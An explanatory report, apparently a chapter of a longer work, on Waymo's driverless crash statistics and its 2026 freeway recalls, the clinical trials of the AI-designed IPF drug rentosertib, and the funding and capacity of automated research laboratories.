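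When Waymo expands, it starts with trials on a closed course and then tests in phases on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Although Waymo's cars drive themselves, the research that improves them is closer to L2. Machines record the drives, run the simulations and install the updates, but people diagnosed the school-bus fault, wrote the fix and approved its release. State regulators control where and how Waymo may operate, and the company had to ask the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) to approve a new vehicle, the Ojai, for passenger service. But Waymo had installed the school-bus fix in every affected car two weeks before its Safety Board, a second internal body, decided to issue a formal recall.

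It is still unclear how well the school-bus update worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes an inquiry that the regulator began on 6 November 2026, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after the update was complete. The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The later incidents built up over almost a year as the fleet grew, whereas the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars passed for every hundred they met.

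### Crash rates through June 2026

Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crashes on roads other than freeways with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
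| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. Waymo's count includes every injury crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

Comparing Waymo's crash rate fairly with that of human drivers is difficult because Waymo must report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, while most human crashes are recorded only if the police file a report. The company therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. It calculates the human rate from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates.

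Waymo then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 injury crashes per million miles.

The last adjustment is for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA researchers estimate make up 32% of the total. It raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, which is still large.

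Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The advantage was smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169, probably because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

The reduction in injuries compared with human drivers also varies by city, mostly because the human injury rate does. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

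### Which human drivers make a fair comparison?

The average human driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Professional drivers might do better. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo with Uber drivers in San Francisco and found a much smaller gap, with 14.1 crashes of any severity per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for Uber drivers. But Waymo had then driven only about a million miles there, so its rate was based on 14 crashes, and the true rate could plausibly have been from 8 to 24. The comparison also included minor crashes, which driverless companies tend to report more fully.

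Waymo responds that no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers are good enough to repeat the comparison for injuries. For its own tests of collision avoidance, it uses the standard of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger, which is stricter than that of the average driver.

Having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and still 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features.

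The estimates of how far people drive are also imperfect. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes. But this comparison cannot show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash less often overall.

Waymo's researchers did much of the work on crash rates, but the company publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can check the results. The comparison is still incomplete because the traffic counts do not separate daytime from nighttime driving, though crash rates are higher at night, and none of the cities included gets much snow.

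### Why deaths take longer to judge than injuries

If deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a fleet has to drive so far that a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were r. This gives

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r.

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher.

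Waymo's 271 million miles fall just short of the 275 million required, and that figure assumes no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet was safer than the national average. Showing that its death rate was below half the average would take 550 million miles without a death. The national average is also only a rough benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

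Injury crashes are easier to judge than deaths because they are much more common. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about 1,000 injury crashes but only about three deaths. A fleet no safer than human drivers could drive that far without a death by luck, but it could not have as few as 183 injury crashes by luck. Minor collisions are even more common. In 2020, Waymo needed only 6.1 million miles with trained operators to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions.

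The injury record is evidence about deaths only to the extent that the same faults cause both. A car could be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that is deadly at 65 miles an hour.

### How much old evidence survives an update

The 3/r rule also assumes that the rate stays the same, but the software keeps changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It notes that recent driving counts for more because there is more of it. About 37% of the miles through June 2026 came from the previous six months.

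Restarting the mileage count after each software release would be impractical. In an earlier safety update, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, a new release would need 69 weeks without a death to reach 275 million miles. The release that caused the school-bus problem was in use for less than three months.

Insurers have a similar problem when they set a price for a customer whose circumstances have changed. They often use credibility weighting, which counts past claims according to how informative they are. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles with its old software and 20 million with a new release, all without a death. If each old mile counts for a quarter of a new one, the fleet has the equivalent of 70 million miles. The 3/r rule then shows only that the death rate is below 4.3 per 100 million miles, about four times the national average. If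 the old miles count in full, the limit is 1.4. The limit therefore depends heavily on the weight, which cannot be determined from the crash data alone.

A single weight for all the old miles is also too crude. An update might leave a car's braking unchanged but completely change how it behaves around school buses. The old miles would then still be good evidence about its braking, but nearly worthless for predicting how it behaves around buses.

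Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from a bad one, but it mainly catches common faults. If an update raised the rate of injury crashes by half, Waymo would need about 50 million miles of driving with the new software to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The whole fleet drives that far in about three months, but it would take far longer if only a tenth of the cars had the update. Engineers therefore need to watch for errors that happen more often than crashes, such as driving past a school bus's extended stop arm.

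### The freeway closures of 2026

The clearest examples of problems that earlier driving had not resolved come from freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers Waymo's first recall over freeway construction, describes 13 incidents in spring 2026. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

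All 13 incidents happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same unusual place, whereas human drivers make different ones. The 3/r rule assumes that events are independent, so it can overstate how much a fleet has learned from its mileage. A million miles on familiar roads is little evidence of how the cars will respond to an unfamiliar arrangement of cones, and one such arrangement can produce seven incidents in a day.

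The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving, and in June Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. The recall report gives 25 June as the start of the return to freeways, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return in late July. The first cars may have returned in June and ordinary passenger service may have resumed later.

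The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

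California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the latest incidents came after corrective action for those in May. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway service nationwide. The 82% figure is unaffected because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes that injured someone. The DMV acted because of the danger to road workers, before a car had hit one.

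Waymo also issued two recalls that month, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. The other was for the closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November Waymo had no permanent fix for that problem, so its driverless cars were staying off freeways but still serving surface streets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has set no date for a decision.

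Flooding exposed a similar weakness. A fleet can drive for years in dry cities without learning much about floods. In May, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### What carries over to other fields

Waymo is unusually well placed to learn from use. It owns every car, the cars' sensors record what happens around them, and a software fix can reach the whole fleet in two weeks. A battery manufacturer may learn little about how customers treat its cells and cannot change the chemistry of those it has already sold, so a failure mostly helps it design the next model. Waymo's approach would suit laboratory robots better than batteries. If many laboratories used the same robot and shared their records, its maker could learn from every dropped vial and send all of them the same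 correction. A bad update would usually ruin samples rather than kill people.

Evidence from deployment is realistic but weakly controlled. Waymo may enter a new city, introduce a new vehicle and update its software within a few months, so a change in the crash rate could have several causes. The same difficulty arose when GPT-5 gained new tools at the same time as Ginkgo improved its lysate. Waymo could reduce the problem by releasing each update in stages and choosing at random which cars receive it first. The old and new versions would then drive the same streets in the same weeks, and a difference in their records would probably come from the software. Even then, detecting a difference in rare events would require a great many miles of driving.

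Ordinary use also provides data only on situations that happen to arise. SynAgent could deliberately grow films at temperatures where it predicted failure, but Waymo cannot responsibly send driverless cars towards road crews to find out which arrangements of cones the cars handle badly. It has to test those arrangements on a closed course or in simulation, and then show that the results apply to real roads.

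Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo, but the cars can also put people at risk who have not agreed to take part, such as a worker repairing a freeway at night when a car drives into the closed lane. A new drug, by contrast, has to go through trials in consenting patients before doctors can prescribe it widely.

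## An AI-designed drug in clinical trials

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring without reversing it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein that the drug targets and to design the molecule. In September 2026 the drug entered a phase III trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The AI-assisted stage took about 18 months. If everything goes to plan, the whole project will take about 11 years, because Insilico has to recruit enough patients and then wait to see whether the drug helps them.

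### Choosing the protein and designing the molecule

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, called the target, and changing what it does. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's PandaOmics software ranked possible targets for IPF. The software combined data from patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from publications, grant applications and clinical trials. People narrowed the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off, and filtered out targets that were already familiar or that a small molecule could not block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, dates this result to the end of 2019.

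Biologists had already linked TNIK to several of the signals that drive scarring, but according to Ren's team nobody had studied it as a target in IPF. The company had tested its ranking method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies later pursued. This tests whether the software can predict the industry's choices, many of which fail.

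A second program, Chemistry42, designed molecules to block the enzyme TNIK. People chose which pocket in the enzyme the molecule should fill and one bond it had to form there. Thirty generative models then proposed structures and shared their scores as they ran. These molecules were new, so a laboratory had to make them before they could be tested, unlike the stock compounds to which Eve, the robot that screened compounds for malaria, was limited.

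Some early compounds blocked TNIK at very low concentrations, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly and they barely dissolved in water. More rounds of design and testing led to rentosertib, which became Insilico Medicine's official candidate in February 2021, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules in each programme and needs 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods.

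Laboratories tested rentosertib on 430 kinases and found that it blocked TNIK most strongly, though it also affected others involved in scarring. In mice with lungs scarred by bleomycin, a toxic drug, the lowest dose cut the scarred area by more than half and higher doses by more than three-quarters. Contract laboratories did the animal experiments. This part of the project fits L2 because software proposed compounds, and people tested them and decided which to take forward.

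The first human test, in Australia, used a tiny injected dose. A phase I trial, which tests safety and how the body handles a drug, followed in New Zealand with 78 healthy volunteers. They received either the drug or a placebo, with the drug given in single doses of up to 120 milligrams or daily for a week. The side effects were mild, and the amount of drug in the blood halved about every 7 to 12 hours. A second phase I trial in China gave similar results.

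### The phase 2a trial

Insilico began testing rentosertib in patients in April 2023, at 22 hospitals and clinics in China. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) summarises them. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking.

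| Group | Patients | Share with any adverse event | Patients with a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The trial was designed mainly to measure safety, and it met this primary endpoint because overall rates of adverse events were similar across the groups. Insilico Medicine described serious adverse events as rare, but by AJMC's figures 16 of the 71 patients had one, including 7 of the 18 who took the highest daily dose all at once. With groups this small, the excess over placebo could be due to chance. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, and the company says all adverse events cleared up once patients stopped.

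The encouraging result was a rise in forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients taking 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the placebo group lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

The groups differed by 118.7 millilitres. Combining the two published intervals gives a margin of error of roughly √(87.5² + 95.9²), or 130 millilitres, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −11 to 249 millilitres. The drug may work very well, but by this rough calculation the trial did not quite rule out that it has no effect. Evidence on quality of life was largely inconclusive, although GEN reports that a cough score improved at the highest dose.

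### Why 12 weeks and 71 patients are not enough

The number of patients determines how small an effect a trial can detect. If results vary between patients with a standard deviation s, a trial with n₁ and n₂ patients in two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

d = 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The intervals above imply that s was about 200 millilitres. With groups of 18 and 17, d is about 190 millilitres. The trial could therefore easily have missed a useful drug, and an apparent success was likely to overstate the benefit. Two patients, one of them on placebo, each had readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 millilitres, so the researchers were unsure of their starting FVC. An error of that size in one of 17 patients would move the group's average by 35 millilitres. Insilico also analysed the results without these two patients.

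A benefit at 12 weeks may not last. Nerandomilast, another IPF drug, appeared to stabilise FVC in a 12-week phase 2 trial of 147 patients (Healio, 2025). In a 52-week phase 3 trial of 1,177 patients, it slowed the loss of lung function but did not stop it (AJMC, 2025).

Small trials can also mislead researchers about the dose. Insilico points out that FVC improved as the dose of rentosertib rose. But in October 2026 the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb announced results from a trial of its IPF drug admilparant in about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lower dose significantly improved FVC compared with placebo, while the higher dose's effect was not statistically significant.

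Detecting rare harms also requires more patients. By the 3/r rule from the section on driverless cars, a side effect that occurs in one patient in 18 could by chance have affected none of the 54 patients who took rentosertib.

The phase III trial should reduce these uncertainties by giving 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. GeneOnline reports that it will run at 47 centres in China and measure the annual rate of decline in FVC. If the two groups are equal in size and results vary as much as before, the trial could detect a difference of about 63 millilitres, though results will probably vary more over a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient's dose on 9 September and calls this the world's first phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. No regulator has approved rentosertib.

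### Where the eleven years go

Zhavoronkov told reporters in July that AI helps a company reach a candidate quickly, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". The phase III dates in the timeline below are those he and his colleagues gave, as Proffitt reports them. The early dates are approximate, based on the company's figures of 18 months from the start to a candidate and 30 months to clinical testing. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* gives the second figure.

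| Stage | Dates | Months | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and molecule | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 | Computation, chemistry, cell and animal tests |
| Preparing for human trials | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 | Safety studies, manufacturing, permission |
| Phase I | February 2022 to April 2023 | 14 | Step-by-step dosing of volunteers |
| Phase 2a, up to publication | April 2023 to June 2025 | 26 | Recruitment, 12 weeks of treatment, analysis |
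| Preparing phase III | June 2025 to September 2026 | 15 | Planning, funding, talks with regulators |
| Recruiting for phase III | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Finding willing, eligible patients |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 | 52 weeks of treatment |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 | Writing and checking documents |
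| Review | March 2030 to September 2030 | 6 | The regulator |

The total is 133 months. Even if AI had found the target and molecule instantly, the total would be 115 months, or about nine and a half years, which is 14% less. If the company's comparison with traditional discovery is fair, AI has already saved one to two and a half years.

Yet dosing requires only about 15 of the remaining 115 months, because patients take the drug for at most 12 weeks in phase 2a and 52 weeks in phase III. Recruitment for phase III alone will take 26 months, with each centre enrolling about one patient every four months. Doubling that rate would save 13 months, nearly as much as if discovery took no time at all. AI could search hospital records for suitable patients, but IPF is uncommon, other companies want the same people for their trials, and each patient has to agree.

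AI has not yet made drug development faster across the industry. IQVIA (2026), a company that analyses drug research, found that development times had grown to match the longest of the past decade.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The best-known count, published in 2024, covers molecules that had completed trials by the end of 2023. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that the phase I sample was 24 molecules and the phase II sample was smaller. The table compares the results with older industry estimates cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* and with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rates cited in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026).

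| Phase | AI-discovered drugs | Older industry estimates | FDA rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24, or 88% | 40–65% | About 70% |
| II | About 40% | About 40% | About 33% |
| III | Too few results for a rate | Not given | 25–30% |

The phase I advantage depends on which figures are compared. With 24 molecules, the true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 97%, a range that only just includes the FDA's figure for all drugs. In more recent IQVIA data, phase I success was 75% for AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies. The phase II figure is even less certain. Four successes in ten trials, for example, would be consistent with a true rate between 12% and 74%.

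*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether blocking the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. The choice of projects may also have contributed to the phase I result, since many AI companies have worked on familiar targets with known safety risks. The same review warns that the sample of molecules was small and not random.

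### Choosing better candidates

Most of the cost of a new drug comes from trials and failures, according to ProMarket, so choosing candidates more accurately could matter more than finding them faster. At the FDA's success rates of 70% in phase I and 33% in phase II, and assuming 27.5% in phase III, a drug that enters phase I has about a 6% chance of passing all three phases. Raising phase I success to 88% would increase this to 8%. Doubling phase II success would increase it to 13%, so companies would need to start trials of about eight drugs, instead of sixteen, for each one that passed.

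There is little evidence yet that AI can select drugs that will succeed in trials. Insilico uses a program called inClinico to predict trial outcomes, but there are few comparable cases on which to base a prediction about a new target. Several AI-assisted drugs have disappointed in patients. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, lists a Recursion drug with limited efficacy and a failed lead drug at BenevolentAI, which then cut 30% of its workforce. Better selection would also not shorten the trials of a drug that works.

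### Trials that adapt

In an adaptive trial, researchers write rules in advance for changing the trial as results arrive. They might drop a weak dose, enrol more patients or stop early. A single trial could choose the best dose and continue directly into the main comparison with placebo. For rentosertib, such a design might have removed much of the 15-month gap between the phase 2a publication and the first phase 3 dose.

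Adaptation works best when results arrive quickly, which they do not in IPF. If rentosertib's phase III trial recruits at a steady rate, 71% of its patients will have joined by the time a quarter of them have completed a year of treatment. Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false positive. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold give about a 14% chance of declaring a useless drug effective, so researchers have to set a stricter threshold for each check. Early results from a few patients might also lead them to drop the wrong dose.

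A related approach uses data from placebo patients in older trials. ConsultantLive describes a 26-week trial of the IPF drug deupirfenidone that compared four groups totalling 257 patients. Its statistical model included placebo data from three earlier studies. Such a model can give less weight to old data that disagree with the new, but the results may still be misleading if care has changed. In nerandomilast's phase III trial, 78% of patients were already taking a standard drug that slows the disease. Comparing them with untreated patients from an older trial would make almost any new drug look better. The deupirfenidone trial reduced this problem by enrolling only patients who were not taking such drugs.

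### Markers that change before patients do

Trials could also end sooner if a blood test or scan predicted the eventual benefit. Researchers call such a measurement a surrogate marker when they use it in place of outcomes that matter to patients, such as living longer or breathing more easily. In the phase 2a trial, the highest dose of rentosertib lowered three blood proteins associated with scarring and raised one that reduces inflammation. These changes correlated with improvements in FVC and suggest that the drug is acting as intended. But the correlation comes from the same few patients and does not show that people with better markers will live longer.

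Another IPF drug, bexotegrast, shows that a marker can be badly misleading. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that 12 weeks of treatment reduced the signal from collagen, the main protein in scar tissue, by 20% on lung scans. FVC also declined more slowly. But in early 2025 its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a larger trial because patients taking the drug had more IPF-related adverse events than those on placebo.

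In a classic case from heart medicine, doctors gave drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular beats predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later compared two of these drugs with placebo. The drugs corrected the heartbeat but killed patients through other effects, and 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

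A marker becomes trustworthy only after long trials have shown that changing it also changes patients' outcomes, and that link may not hold for a drug that works in a new way. Even FVC is partly a substitute for those outcomes. It measures something important to people with IPF, but researchers testing nerandomilast also recorded how long patients went before a hospital stay or death.

### Testing on tissue and in simulation

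Human tissue can expose some problems before a trial begins. Tests on liver extracts showed that the early compounds would not last long enough in the body. Ren's team later tested rentosertib on lung cells from three people with IPF and three healthy donors. The drug blocked a marker of scarring in both groups and generally worked at lower concentrations in the patients' cells.

But these tests lasted days, and the researchers triggered the scarring response with a single chemical signal. Cells in a dish cannot show whether a drug will cause diarrhoea or whether a patient will breathe better in a year. More elaborate models can connect several kinds of tissue, but none can reproduce a whole patient with decades of lung disease. Tissue tests can therefore eliminate poor candidates sooner, but they cannot replace the final trial.

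Computer models of cells are even cheaper. Before making the drug, Ren and colleagues simulated the loss of TNIK in scar-forming lung cells. The simulation predicted changes in a group of genes that control growth, and rentosertib later lowered the activity of genes in the same pathway in laboratory-grown cells. This helps support the mechanism, though those cells were from a lung cancer line, not the scar-forming type in the simulation.

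The main weakness is that a model can be right about a gene but still wrongly predict how a patient will respond to a drug. It is trained on measurements of cells, so it may not be able to predict how the drug affects the liver or interacts with another medicine. Before a model could replace a year of treatment in a trial, it would have to correctly predict the results of many such years.

### Who answers to the patients

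Software could take over much of the technical work of a trial, such as searching records for eligible patients, drafting documents, analysing scans and flagging unusual side effects. People would still have to take responsibility for giving patients an unproven drug.

One reason is that patients must consent. Some patients in the phase III trial will take a placebo for a year, although they have a disease that often kills within four years. They need to understand this, and a doctor has to answer their questions and respect a decision to leave. An AI system might explain the trial more clearly and patiently than a busy doctor, but patients also rely on the hospital's promise to care for them if something goes wrong.

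Liability is even harder to transfer to a machine. An injured patient needs someone who can pay compensation, and a reckless doctor can lose the right to practise. Software has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose. If an AI system recommended a harmful dose, its developer, the drug company and the doctor might dispute how to share the blame, but at least one of them would have to accept it.

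Regulators and ethics committees also need a person they can question and, if necessary, stop. Separate committees approved the first human trials of rentosertib in Australia, New Zealand and China. For the phase III trial, Insilico has named Zuojun Xu, a professor at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, as lead investigator. When 7 of 18 patients on one dose have serious adverse events, people have to decide whether the possible benefit justifies giving the drug to more patients, and defend that decision to the patients and the regulator.

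The planned regulatory review of rentosertib accounts for 6 of the project's 133 months, so an instant decision would shorten the project by less than 5%. Regulators affect the timeline more through the evidence they require, since a trial that treats hundreds of patients for a year each takes years to complete. Accepting a shorter trial would bring a good drug to patients sooner, but it would also expose more of them to drugs like bexotegrast, which looked promising at 12 weeks.

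## The cost and supply of automated laboratories

More laboratory robots would do little to shorten rentosertib's trials, which depend on finding patients and waiting for results. In chemistry, materials science and cell biology, however, an AI system's next experiment can start as soon as a suitable machine is free. AI agents can now plan experiments in minutes, as the Bochum group's agent did for its solar-cell material, but the laboratories that could test those plans are few, expensive and hard to copy.

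### How much capacity exists

Laboratory capacity has no common unit. The figures below come from earlier sections, from Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* and from Lila Sciences, a company founded in 2023 to build AI-run laboratories.

| Laboratory | Reported output | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City | Up to 2.2 million experiments a week | Probably one well of cells |
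| Lila's first site | Hundreds of thousands of experiments in total | Tests in biology, chemistry and materials |
| Ginkgo, during the GPT-5 project | More than 36,000 recipes in six months | One protein mixture |
| The A-Lab | 2,455 samples in a year and a half | One baked powder |

The capacities of different automated laboratories can't be meaningfully added together, because the laboratories do different kinds of work. Recursion's robots treat cells and photograph them on plates with 1,536 wells, so a full week's work would fit on about 1,430 plates. That is an enormous capacity for one kind of test, but the same equipment couldn't be used to bake a ceramic.

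### Public programmes

The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the mission's goal as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy leads the mission and already has 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities, such as X-ray sources, where outside scientists can do experiments.

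The American Institute of Physics reported an early round of Genesis Mission awards worth $320 million, mostly to the national laboratories. In October, the Department of Energy added $159 million for 12 second-phase projects, about $13 million each, and put the first year's total at 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

Much of this money pays for models, data and computing. The October projects include a simulation of a fusion machine, a tool for designing microchips and calculations in particle physics. A few are closer to autonomous experiments. Berkeley Lab leads one that aims to run particle accelerators autonomously. SLAC, which operates the X-ray source where Northeastern's agent aligned a crystal, leads another on catalysts (SLAC, 2026). The department has also started a $1 billion research effort with Japan.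 The first project in that effort is to develop laboratory systems powered by AI and robotics, according to the Potomac Officers Club. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for the mission.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Washington State, has gone further than most laboratories in installing robots. In December 2025 the Energy Secretary opened a Ginkgo system there that *Scientific American* prices at $47 million. PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026) sets a goal of including autonomy in every experiment within five years. In March 2026, however, much of the laboratory's automation was still under construction. In the Autonomy Studio, funded from PNNL's internal research budget, a robot was carrying samples to a microscope, and a team was assembling a self-driving laboratory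 for separating critical minerals. The staff of a new platform for growing microbes without oxygen were "working toward" letting AI choose which samples to test next.

The Acceleration Consortium at the University of Toronto has a steadier source of money, a federal grant of 200 million Canadian dollars. The grant is the largest that any Canadian university has received, according to the university's *U of T receives $200-million grant to support Acceleration Consortium's ‘self-driving labs’*. The Robotics Council says the consortium aims to cut the time needed to bring a new material to market from 20 years to as little as one, and the cost from $100 million to as little as $1 million.

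The consortium's grants give some idea of who uses its laboratories, and most of the beneficiaries seem to be at the University of British Columbia and the University of Toronto. In December 2025 the Acceleration Consortium (2025) awarded nearly $400,000 for work at its scale-up laboratory at British Columbia, where researchers try to put early findings to practical use. The Acceleration Consortium's *From fetal health to clean energy* (2026) announced over $2 million for ten more projects from across the University of Toronto, though some of the money may go to studying the social effects of self-driving laboratories rather than using them. People also still work in the laboratories. MaRS's *Automating discovery* describes robot arms doing routine tasks behind glass, with graduate students working around them.

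In Germany, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) runs a smaller system called BioCAR. According to KIT's *Self-Driving Laboratories*, researchers operate two complementary laboratories from a single web application, which connects pipetting robots, chemical analysers and Bayesian optimisation to one electronic notebook. KIT uses it for work such as purifying biological products. In another KIT laboratory, a robot arm carries plates of stem cells between incubators and instruments, according to the institute's *When the Lab Conducts Its Own Research*. The Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart is planning a laboratory for energy and quantum materials. Its *New AMDL to Accelerate Materials Discovery* (2026) still described the laboratory as upcoming when the state's premier visited in January 2026.

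American officials often justify this spending by pointing to China. Michael Witherell, Berkeley Lab's director, told *Scientific American* that "we need to go faster than China", and a congressional commission on biotechnology has called for federal money for new laboratories. In drug chemistry, much of the competition comes from Chinese contractors. American companies send them work that robots in the United States could in principle do.

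### Companies building their own laboratories

Kevin Weil, who used to lead OpenAI's science work, raised $215 million for Warp Sciences in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* that the company plans to build an automated American laboratory for the drug chemistry now outsourced to China. It has no results so far.

Periodic Labs, founded in 2025, has a more ambitious target, a superconductor that works at high temperatures. The company argued in its launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), that autonomous laboratories produce data that "exists nowhere else", including results from failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. It raised $300 million in its first funding round. Its first laboratory mixes and heats powders, as the A-Lab does. Contrary Research, the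 research arm of an investment firm, reports that the founders chose this method because it is cheap and needs no more dexterity than airport coffee-making robots have.

Periodic wants to train its models on the outcomes of experiments, as other companies train theirs on human preferences. The A-Lab dispute shows a risk in this approach, because the lab's software misidentified what was in the crucible, and a model trained on its results would have learned its errors. A superconductor is easier to recognise than a new crystal structure, since its electrical resistance falls to zero and it expels magnetic fields, but researchers have had to retract claims of superconductivity too. Contrary Research found that, as of June 2026, Periodic had some revenue from customers in the semiconductor industry but had not demonstrated a scientific breakthrough.

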